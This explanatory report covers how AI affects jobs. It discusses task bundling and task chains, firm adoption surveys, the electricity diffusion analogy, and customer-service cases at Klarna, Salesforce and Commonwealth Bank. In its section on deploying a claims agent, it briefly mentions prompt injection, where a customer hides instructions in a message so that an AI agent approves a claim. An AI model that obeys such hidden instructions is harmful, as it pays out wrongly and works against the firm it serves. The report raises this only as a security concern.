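Radiology offers an encouraging example from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. According to Works in Progress, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Across the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Digital departments reported results in about half the time, and doctors began to order whole-body CT scans for patients who would not have had them before. But productivity less than doubled, and demand might not keep up with a tenfold rise, since patients need only so many scans.

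### Weak and strong bundles

In the O-ring model, a firm can hand any task to a machine without disturbing the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies jobs whose tasks are costly to separate. It models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can either help with or do by itself.

A job is a weak bundle if its tasks can be separated at little cost. AI then takes over one task and leaves the person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, separation is costly, so AI makes the person better at the job but the person still provides the whole service. Strong bundles protect both jobs and the workers' share of what customers pay. In the model, AI displaces workers in weak bundles only if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic.

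In his Silicon Continent essay, Garicano gives three reasons why tasks can be costly to separate, one of which is unpredictable demand. A customer who reports a small software bug may have a serious problem with the account, so the firm can't decide in advance which calls to give to AI. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a Chinese customer service company that had used its own AI model for two years. The company still needed people to notice what customers weren't saying and to prevent arguments that would end up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that separating this work from the routine calls would mean constantly switching between AI and people, and that the coordination cost "would be too high".

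The experiment at Alibaba suggests that splitting a job's tasks between AI and people has drawbacks, but that they don't always outweigh the benefits. When Alibaba partly split the work this way, chats that the AI agent had to hand over took longer, but standard enquiries still became shorter overall. Customers also gave lower ratings.

Tasks can also belong together because doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the medical history interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, examines jobs in which people learn from one task how to do others. A lawyer who stops reading contracts, for example, may become worse at negotiating them. Workers in such jobs keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, so output rises little or not at all when machines become able to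 do the first few. It rises more when machines can also do the rest of the cluster, because workers no longer need to do one task to stay good at another.

The third reason is that when several people or machines produce something together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, as the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz pointed out. If an AI drafts a report, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, the client can't easily tell whether the draft or the review was at fault. Garicano thinks that clients, banks and regulators will want one person to be responsible for the whole result.

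### Authority and liability

Garicano argues that organisations also need people to settle conflicts. A building contract may set a March deadline but not cover what to do when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so somebody has to decide. Economists call the power to settle such unforeseen matters residual decision rights.

*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a July talk in which Garicano gave three reasons why AI can't hold this authority. People keep private information from a decision-maker they don't trust. Somebody has to be liable when an agent breaks a contract or harms a third party. And when people can't judge whether a decision was right, they judge whether the process was fair. If a firm dismisses a manager whose project fails, the people who lost out can see that the firm has held someone responsible. Dismissing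 an AI agent would not have the same effect. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but the courts, company registries and licensing bodies that support human authority took centuries to develop.

Liability is a weaker reason than trust for a job to survive, because an injured client can sue the company that makes or uses the AI. Works in Progress describes one company that already accepts this liability. Digital Diagnostics makes IDx-DR, a system that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The company carries liability insurance and compensates clinics for damages caused by wrong results, provided they use the system as regulators approved it. The conditions are narrow, since the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and the photographs must be clear.

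In most of radiology, standard malpractice policies now often cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that a single faulty algorithm could harm many patients at once. These rules currently protect radiologists' jobs, but insurers could relax them as they gather evidence on how often AI makes mistakes.

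Even strict rules may protect few workers. If a law requires only an accountant's signature, one accountant might sign work that ten used to prepare. The authority to settle disputes also belongs mostly to managers and senior professionals, so it offers little protection to the entry-level staff whose jobs Amodei warned about in 2025.

### Why the order of tasks matters

Workers usually do their tasks in a particular order, and this affects how much checking AI's work needs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the draft, the data scientist has to check the draft. If AI also finds the data and builds the analysis, the data scientist can still check just the draft, not each step separately. Demirer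 and colleagues call such an unbroken run of AI steps a chain.

Each extra step makes a chain more likely to fail. If the worker keeps trying until the result is good, the expected time is

c ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ),

where c is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the final step once, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one of the k steps right. Demirer and colleagues work through an example with three consecutive steps. The times below are in minutes for illustration.

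| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time using AI on this step alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the worker picks the faster method for each step separately, they do the first two by hand and the third with AI, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. But if AI does all three and the worker checks only the last, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The chain needs about four attempts on average, but each takes the worker only four minutes. Workers can therefore lose a task to AI even when they are better at it, as with the second step here, where AI fails seven times in ten and a person would be faster.

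A check of the final output often won't reveal every mistake made in earlier steps, although the example assumes it will. If the AI fetched last year's sales figures by mistake, the report could still look sound. Demirer and colleagues recognise that longer chains may take longer to check. They show that extending a chain is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step separately, but they do not model errors that the worker never finds.

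Chains also explain why two jobs with the same exposure score may use AI very differently. Suppose a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. Each suitable step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to instruct and check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Counting retries, using AI on one of these steps takes 8.6 minutes on average, which is slower than doing it by hand. But if the two steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and the pair takes an average of 12.2 minutes instead of 16. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues applies this to teaching. A lecturer does research, slides and examples in one block of preparation, which AI could handle together. A tutor mixes the same activities with constant questions to and from the student, so AI is harder to use until it can do all of the tutoring.

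With a success rate of 60% instead of 70%, the pair would take 16.7 minutes, and the worker would be better off without AI. Improvements that only brought the success rate up to 60% would therefore have saved no time. This is why a job can appear unchanged through several generations of models, then change quickly when a new model makes a chain worthwhile.

To test these ideas, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from a catalogue of business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI occurred in unbroken runs more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same level of exposure, AI did a smaller share of the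 steps when the suitable ones were more scattered. These results are correlations, and people in some occupations might use AI for neighbouring steps just because they like it, but the theory fits the results better than a count of exposed tasks does.

### Whether expert or routine work goes

The tasks that remain also determine who can do the job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both spent much of their time on routine record-keeping 40 years ago. Computers took over much of that work. Accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%.

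Autor and Thompson explain the difference by how much expertise the lost tasks required. Accounting software removed filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, which fewer clerks were qualified to do. Scanners and stock systems removed the tracking and pricing calculations that inventory clerks had needed training to do. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking shelves, which many more people could do. Whether a task counts as expert work can also depend on the job. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant.

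To see whether this was a general pattern, they studied 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They judged how much expertise a task required by the words used to describe it, assuming that specialised tasks need specialised words. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations vary), its wages rose by 18%, and its employment tended to fall. Losing tasks separately reduced both wages and employment. When an occupation loses many routine tasks, the rise in required expertise can therefore push its wages up while the loss of tasks pushes them down.

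The wage figures don't necessarily mean that clerks got raises, because an occupation's average wage also rises when its less skilled workers leave. Some of the growth in the number of inventory clerks came from online shopping, which increased the demand for warehouse work. The data also end before LLMs, which can learn some of the expert tasks that earlier software left to people.

Automation can change the same occupation in opposite ways over time. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's systems first removed most of the thinking from warehouse jobs, which became numerous and less skilled. Its robots may now remove the physical work, leaving fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

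### Radiologists, travel agents and accountants

Radiology is the most famous job that experts expected AI to replace. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, Works in Progress reported that US training programmes were offering a record 1,208 posts, 4% more than the year before. The average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than the average in 2015. By then, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, most of them specialised image systems rather than LLMs.

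Garicano treats radiology as a strong bundle because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader objected that the rest included teaching, minor surgical procedures and meals. Many radiologists do no teaching or surgery, so a typical one may well spend most of the working day on images.

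AI has not yet taken over reading scans. Most of the models look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital where they were trained. Regulators also demand much stronger evidence for systems that work without a doctor. Radiology therefore shows that a job can flourish for a decade after AI matches experts on tests. But AI doesn't yet do most of a radiologist's tasks, so we can't tell from radiology what happens to a strong bundle when it does.

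Travel agents are a better test, because the internet did take over most of their work. Searching for flights, comparing hotels and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the job. The job survived, but Garicano reports that employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved to expensive, personalised trips and began to charge planning fees. Agents' average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

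Accounting clerks' pay also rose as their numbers shrank. Garicano calls the clerks' work a weak bundle and the accountant's job a strong one, which fits the official projections for the two occupations. But the projections could prove wrong, and Garicano classified the jobs after their paths had begun to diverge. A real test would measure how costly it is to separate an occupation's tasks before anyone knows what happens to it. Garicano acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

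### When firms redraw the job

All of these protections depend partly on how firms organise work, which they can change. Gans describes a hospital where a radiologist reads images and advises other doctors, while a separate technical team checks the software. If AI begins to read the images, the hospital could combine advising and supervising the AI in one broad job, or split them between a senior doctor and a specialist in AI monitoring. Either way, a skill that used to determine a radiologist's pay may lose its value, and one that hardly mattered may become central. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find that such changes in a job's tasks have large effects on earnings, which differ widely between workers, so someone can gain or lose a great deal while keeping the same job title.

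Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a proposal for AI to handle some scans, radiologists to handle others, and the two to share the rest according to how complex and clear each case is. If hospitals could sort scans reliably, they would no longer need a radiologist for every one, and the job's bundle of tasks would weaken even though radiologists would still read the difficult cases.

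In his July talk, Garicano argued that the main threat to workers is unbundling. If coordination becomes easier, AI can take over more tasks and leave only a small part of the job, which more people can do for less pay. LLMs may well make coordination easier, since they can summarise a case for the next person and keep a record of what has happened. A call centre whose AI passed on a full and accurate history of each conversation would lose less time at every handover, and unpredictable demand would protect fewer of its staff.

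Easier coordination need not break jobs up, however. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else requires that person to reconstruct what the expert already knows. In his model, automation splits a job when the machine has standard inputs and outputs that anyone can use, but can broaden it when running the machine requires knowledge that only the worker has. Demirer and colleagues also find that better AI could make jobs broader or narrower.

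Broadening one person's job can eliminate someone else's. Gans's model includes a case in which the most expert job survives because its tasks belong together, while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears. In the law firm, the partner would keep the clients and the strategy, use AI to review documents, and no longer hire a junior lawyer to review them. Autor asks whether people can develop good judgement without first doing such routine work. If they can't, the firm will eventually struggle to find anyone able to do the 10% of the work that remains for the partner.

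## Why do firms adopt AI more slowly than it improves?

Before a law firm can do without junior lawyers, it has to buy an AI system, get its staff to use it regularly and redesign the work around it. Economists call this process diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through firms and into the way they work. It involves four lags: from a model's release to its purchase, then to regular use, then to redesigned work, and finally to lower staffing. Most surveys of AI "adoption" cover only the early stages, so they can show rapid growth even where work has changed little.

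### How many firms use AI?

The main official US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

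These figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the share jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the Bureau began to ask about any business function. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", so later figures may not be comparable either.

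Eurostat, the EU statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from about 13.5% a year earlier. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 35% of firms of that size used some kind of AI in June 2026, about three times the share in late 2023, but only 18% used LLMs.

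Other sources give much higher adoption rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate card and payment software company, were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Ramp's customers may be keener on new technology than the average firm.

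| Source | Which firms | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | Employers of all sizes | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with 10 or more staff | Use of at least one AI technology | 20% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK firms with 10 or more staff | Use of at least one AI technology | 35% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Executives say that the firm uses AI | 69% |
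| FRED Blog, September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's data | Payment for an AI product | Over 50% |

Surveys of workers show higher AI use than surveys of firms, partly because many people work for the large firms that use AI most and partly because some use chatbots without their employer's involvement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of US firms that had adopted AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work.

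Firms that adopt AI often use it only a little. Only 10% of the British firms that use AI told the ONS that they use it extensively. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Even fewer firms have redesigned work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed extra questions that the Census Bureau asked last winter. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

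Effects on staffing were rarer. Tabarrok reports that 2.0% of businesses said AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms which used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations were more likely to report cuts. After accounting for these differences, it finds no significant link between cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. This is a correlation, and firms that were already planning cuts may have invested more in AI. But it is consistent with the four lags, which suggest that giving workers chatbots won't affect staffing at least until the firm changes how the work is done.

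### What models could do and what people use them for

The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET, then compares this observed use with estimates of which tasks an LLM could speed up. The Decoder describes a wide gap between potential and observed use in nearly every job category. Programmers had the highest observed coverage, at about 75% of their tasks.

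*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) examined the Index's scores for 756 occupations, which run from zero to 0.745. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers scored just below programmers, but the median was zero, and only 67 occupations scored above 0.3. This is far narrower than the potential reach that *GPTs are GPTs* estimated in 2023.

Slow adoption explains only part of the gap between what LLMs could do and what firms use them for. Estimates of what LLMs could do leave out how often they fail. Anthropic found in January 2026 that its estimates of job exposure changed when it accounted for Claude's success rate on each task. People have sensibly kept doing some of the tasks in the gap themselves.

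The Index also covers only one company's models. It leaves out an accountant who uses ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, and it probably exaggerates programmers' lead because Claude is especially popular with them. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that people use Claude more in rich countries and in parts of the United States with many knowledge workers, so its users are not a cross-section of the workforce. The conversations also don't show whether anybody used the answer, or whether a firm changed its staffing as a result. Anthropic (2026) began surveying users in April to learn about effects outside the conversations. These users reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data for their occupations implied. People may overestimate this, as METR's programmers overestimated their own speed, but the survey suggests that observed use is a low estimate of what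 models can do.

### What has to happen after the purchase

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to settle claims for damaged deliveries. The order is in one system, the courier's record is in another, and photographs of the damage are in somebody's inbox. A clerk has a login for each and knows that the customer numbers don't match. The agent needs software that connects it to all three, and the firm has to decide what it may read and change. If it inherits the clerk's access, it may find salary files that the clerk could have opened but never looked for.

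The agent also needs to know the rules, some of which nobody has written down. Under the manual, every claim needs a photograph, but the clerks waive this for one large customer and insist on it for another who has cheated before. The people setting up the agent can watch the clerks and ask questions, or let the agent make mistakes and correct them. Either approach takes weeks of staff time.

Before the agent can pay anyone, the security team will want to know whether a customer could get a claim approved by hiding instructions in a message. This attack is called prompt injection, and it sometimes works. Lawyers will ask whether the firm may send customers' data to the AI supplier and, as in radiology, who is liable for a mistake.

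All this work is a fixed cost, which firms with many similar cases can recover sooner. If connecting and testing the agent costs $200,000, and it saves $4 per claim after running costs and checking, the wholesaler needs 50,000 claims to recover the money. A firm with 100,000 claims a year would recover it in six months, while one with 5,000 would take ten years. An agent that reads long records and makes several attempts costs more to run, which can remove much of the $4 saving.

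Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to delay a project that is already worth doing. With 20,000 claims a year, the wholesaler would save $80,000 a year and recover its $200,000 set-up cost in two and a half years. But if better models halved that cost within a year, waiting would reduce the set-up cost by $100,000, more than the $80,000 in savings the firm would forgo.

The firm may still not see these savings unless it reorganises. If the agent prepares each claim in minutes but a manager approves claims only on Fridays, customers wait almost as long as before. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

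In surveys, firms report more ordinary obstacles. The most common in earlier ONS research were difficulty finding a use for AI, its cost and a lack of expertise. In June 2026, 41% of firms with at least ten employees reported no obstacles, and few mentioned regulation. However, a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails has no reason to discover that its old systems don't connect. Obstacles like the wholesaler's appear only when a firm tries to hand over a whole process. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes a survey of small and medium-sized European companies in which most users of AI or automated management tools called their use limited and experimental.

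US firms also seem to be adopting AI about as fast as they intend to. TechInformed summarises a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with what they did. In 2023, firms expected their use of AI to grow faster than it did. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Most firms that were not using AI had not planned to, so unexpected obstacles can't explain much of the recent delay in starting to use it.

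### How factories adopted electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

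A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts under the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. They might have to stop the whole factory to repair one section.

At first many owners replaced the steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose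 sharply in the 1920s, 40 years after Edison's power station. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

A firm that gives its staff a chatbot without changing how they work resembles a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Keeping old processes would also explain why large effects on productivity have not yet appeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found that growth in total factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital don't account for, had not departed from its recent level. That finding is also consistent with AI not being very useful.

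David's dates are a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take. Firms already have computers and internet connections, so they can start using a new model on the day of its release without constructing new buildings. Anthropic observed in September 2025 that AI use, like the use of earlier technologies, was concentrated in a few places and tasks, but that it was spreading faster. Unlike electric motors, AI can also do some of the work of installing itself, such as writing the software that connects two old systems or turning recorded calls into a manual.

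Other differences could make AI adoption slower. An electric motor did one thing reliably, and an owner who rebuilt a factory around it could expect the design to last for decades. A firm that redesigns its work around the weaknesses of this year's model may have to redesign it again next year, and it also has to keep checking the model's output.

The percentages are not directly comparable either. David's figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, whereas the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI at all in a two-week period. A closer comparison would use the share of work done with AI. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week, so by that measure AI has not got much further than electric motors had in 1899.

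### Are institutions or capabilities the brake?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a path like electricity's, though not necessarily over the same number of years. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators there want evidence from real use before they allow wider use, and they still need that evidence when the model improves.

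Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with such explanations. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls the idea of a diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", meaning a comforting excuse for what the models can't yet do. Firms hire people all the time, he argues, and an AI that really matched a human worker would be easier to bring in than a new employee. It could read the firm's messages and documents in minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. He adds that employers can't be sure how good an applicant is, whereas every copy of a tested model would be equally good. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that human-level AI will be able to join an economy straight away in whatever way skilled and experienced immigrants do.

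The hiring argument explains much of the wholesaler's trouble. A new clerk also has to learn the unwritten rules by asking colleagues, and can use three incompatible systems without special software. If an agent could learn the rules and use the systems as well as a person, most of the $200,000 would be unnecessary. The security team's worry is partly about capability too, since a hidden sentence in an email wouldn't lead an experienced clerk to approve a claim.

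Immigrants are a less helpful example than Byrnes suggests. Many foreign-trained doctors spend years requalifying before they may practise in a new country, even if they are highly skilled. Immigrants who can start work at once rely on institutions that already suit human workers, such as employment contracts, references and courts that can hold them responsible. Firms and governments would have to create equivalents for AI, however capable the models become.

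Patel also infers from AI companies' revenue that their models lack capability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks firms would pay trillions for AI that could do their work. But revenue depends on price as well as usefulness. If competition led AI companies to charge $5 for work that would cost $100 in wages, they could replace a great deal of labour and still earn only a twentieth of what the workers were paid.

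Differences between countries favour Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. Danish firms are eight times as likely as Romanian firms to use AI, although both can buy the same models. Differences in industry and language may explain part of the gap. The ONS's finding that better-managed British firms are more likely to adopt AI also supports their explanation. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for both explanations. The readiness of a firm's workforce seemed to be a key influence on adoption. But among the usual measures of an occupation's exposure to AI, those based on AI's results in tests predicted adoption best, as one would expect if firms adopt AI where it works.

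### The test of coding agents

Patel makes an exception for coding, where he accepts that AI is already widely useful. Programmers rank at the top of the Anthropic Economic Index, while the typical occupation scores zero. This suggests that institutions alone do not set the pace of adoption, because a bank's programmers work under the same lawyers, security rules and executives as its other staff.

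The timing also supports Patel. AI slowed programmers down in METR's early 2025 trial, yet many of the programmers METR approached for a trial that began in August 2025 were unwilling to work without it. Institutions in software can't have changed much in those few months, but the agents had become considerably better.

However, software was also unusually ready for agents. Programmers keep their work as text in shared repositories that record every change, so an agent can read all of it and a person can undo what the agent does. Automated tests catch many errors before customers see them. Programmers can often install a new tool themselves, without waiting for a company-wide project. They developed these practices over decades to help people work together on code, so they had already done much of the reorganising before agents arrived. An equally capable agent would probably have spread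 more slowly in an accounts department whose records are in inboxes and old databases.

Even in software, the later lags remain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on human reviewers grew about as fast as the output of code. Anthropic has fewer obstacles than almost any other firm, since it makes the models and its staff know them well. Yet *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention had become the bottleneck there too. By August, the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees had begun to build tools for monitoring the agents instead.

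Capability therefore seems to explain most of the difference in how quickly programmers and other office workers took up AI. It explains less of what happens afterwards, when a firm has to decide which of the agents' work people will still read and who is responsible for the rest. A more reliable agent would make those decisions easier, but the firm would need some experience with the agent to know how far to trust it.

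## What happened when companies put AI in workers' place?

Customer service is the clearest test so far of whether AI can take over people's jobs. The work consists of separate conversations, mostly in writing, and customers often ask the same questions. Firms already record how many conversations they handle, how satisfied customers are and how many come back with the same problem, so they can compare AI with the people who did the work before.

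### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's models in early 2024 and announced that it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats. Customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna had needed about 3,000 agents and now needed a little over 2,000. The agents worked for outside suppliers, so Klarna could use fewer of them without laying off any of its own employees.

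By these figures, the chatbot handled two-thirds of the chats but reduced the number of agents by less than a quarter. It probably took the quickest enquiries, and agents may have had other work, such as phone calls. Gergely Orosz, who writes about the software industry, tested the chatbot in 2024. According to Ivanova (2025), *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, he said it recited the company's documents accurately and then passed him on, acting "basically as a filter to get to customer support".

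In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the cost-cutting had gone too far and had led to "lower quality". Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always speak to a human. The pilot for this plan had two agents, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the Bloomberg interview. They worked remotely and chose when to log in, and Klarna hoped that such staff would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. The recruits were therefore meant to replace other people rather than the chatbot, although many newspapers presented the plan as the failure of Klarna's AI. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, was not replacing employees who left.

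The chatbot later took on more work, and by November 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose over the year, from $42 million to $50 million, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. But the number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told the publication that customers had complained of generic answers, and that Klarna may have wanted to look efficient before it sold shares to the public in September 2025.

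Klarna's own workforce has shrunk much more than its use of outside agents. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that it fell from more than 7,000 in 2022 to under 3,000 in early 2026. The decline began before the chatbot existed. In 2022 Klarna laid off about 800 people because investors had lost enthusiasm for companies like it, and Siemiatkowski has said AI had nothing to do with those layoffs. Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023 and let its staff shrink as people left. It reports that since the end of 2022 its headcount has fallen by 49% while revenue has grown by 104%. Figures like these could result from replacing workers with AI, or from hiring too many people during a boom and then continuing to grow.

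Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs. About 20% of staff leave each year, so the company would fall below 2,000 in about two years if it replaced nobody. It could therefore hire many people and still meet his forecast. He also expects to keep the people who deal with large retailers such as Nike, because that business depends on personal relationships.

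### Salesforce's 4,000 support posts

At the end of August 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, said on a podcast that he had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Fortune, 2025). Salesforce had put its AI agents, which it sells to other firms as Agentforce, on its own help website. According to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, the AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations over the same period, and customers were about equally satisfied with both.

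Salesforce later reported that the AI had held 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, which allows a rough check on Benioff's claim. Suppose the AI also resolved 63% of its first 1.5 million conversations, and the rest went on to a person and are counted among the 1.5 million that people handled. Without AI, people would then have handled about 2.4 million conversations, so AI removed 39% of their work, which is close to the 44% fall in jobs. But some customers who asked the AI a question would otherwise have searched the help pages and never contacted anyone, so AI removed less work than this estimate.

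According to TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025, a much smaller percentage than the fall in support posts. This may be because many of the posts were cut late in the period, or because some of the money saved on staff was spent on running the AI.

It is also unclear how many people lost their jobs. A spokesperson told reporters that Salesforce had fewer support cases and no longer replaced support engineers who left. Salesforce also says it moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business. If people left at Klarna's rate of 20% a year, about 1,200 of the 9,000 would have gone in eight months. Those departures and the hundreds of moves would still leave well over a thousand posts unexplained.

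Benioff had reasons to credit AI whether or not it deserved the credit. His company sells the product he was praising. *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, from an investor's newsletter called FastForward, suggests the cuts may also reflect pressure from activist shareholders, who buy stakes in companies to push for higher profits.

Salesforce has since become more cautious about LLMs. SightsIn Plus, a human resources news site, reports that the company's engineers found the models leaving out instructions when given more than eight at once. It quotes a senior executive, Sanjna Parulekar, as saying "all of us were more confident about large language models a year ago". The company responded by giving more of the work to software that follows fixed rules, rather than by bringing the support staff back.

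### A bank that reversed its decision

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs because of AI. It announced the cuts in July 2025, saying that a new AI voice system for answering calls had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the redundancies before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, said that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them.

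Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week did not obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. If an agent takes 40 calls a day, or 200 a week, that reduction would free about ten agents. The true number would be lower, because automated systems tend to resolve the shorter calls.

The customer service company that Garicano's co-author visited in Hangzhou kept its human agents because its managers thought that switching between AI and people would cost too much. Klarna and Salesforce also switch, but usually only once, when the AI can't resolve a problem and passes the customer to a person. That works if most customers who start with a simple question don't go on to ask harder ones. The Hangzhou account, which Silicon Continent uses to support a theory, is based on one visit and one manager. It shows that a firm can reasonably choose to keep its agents, but not how many firms do.

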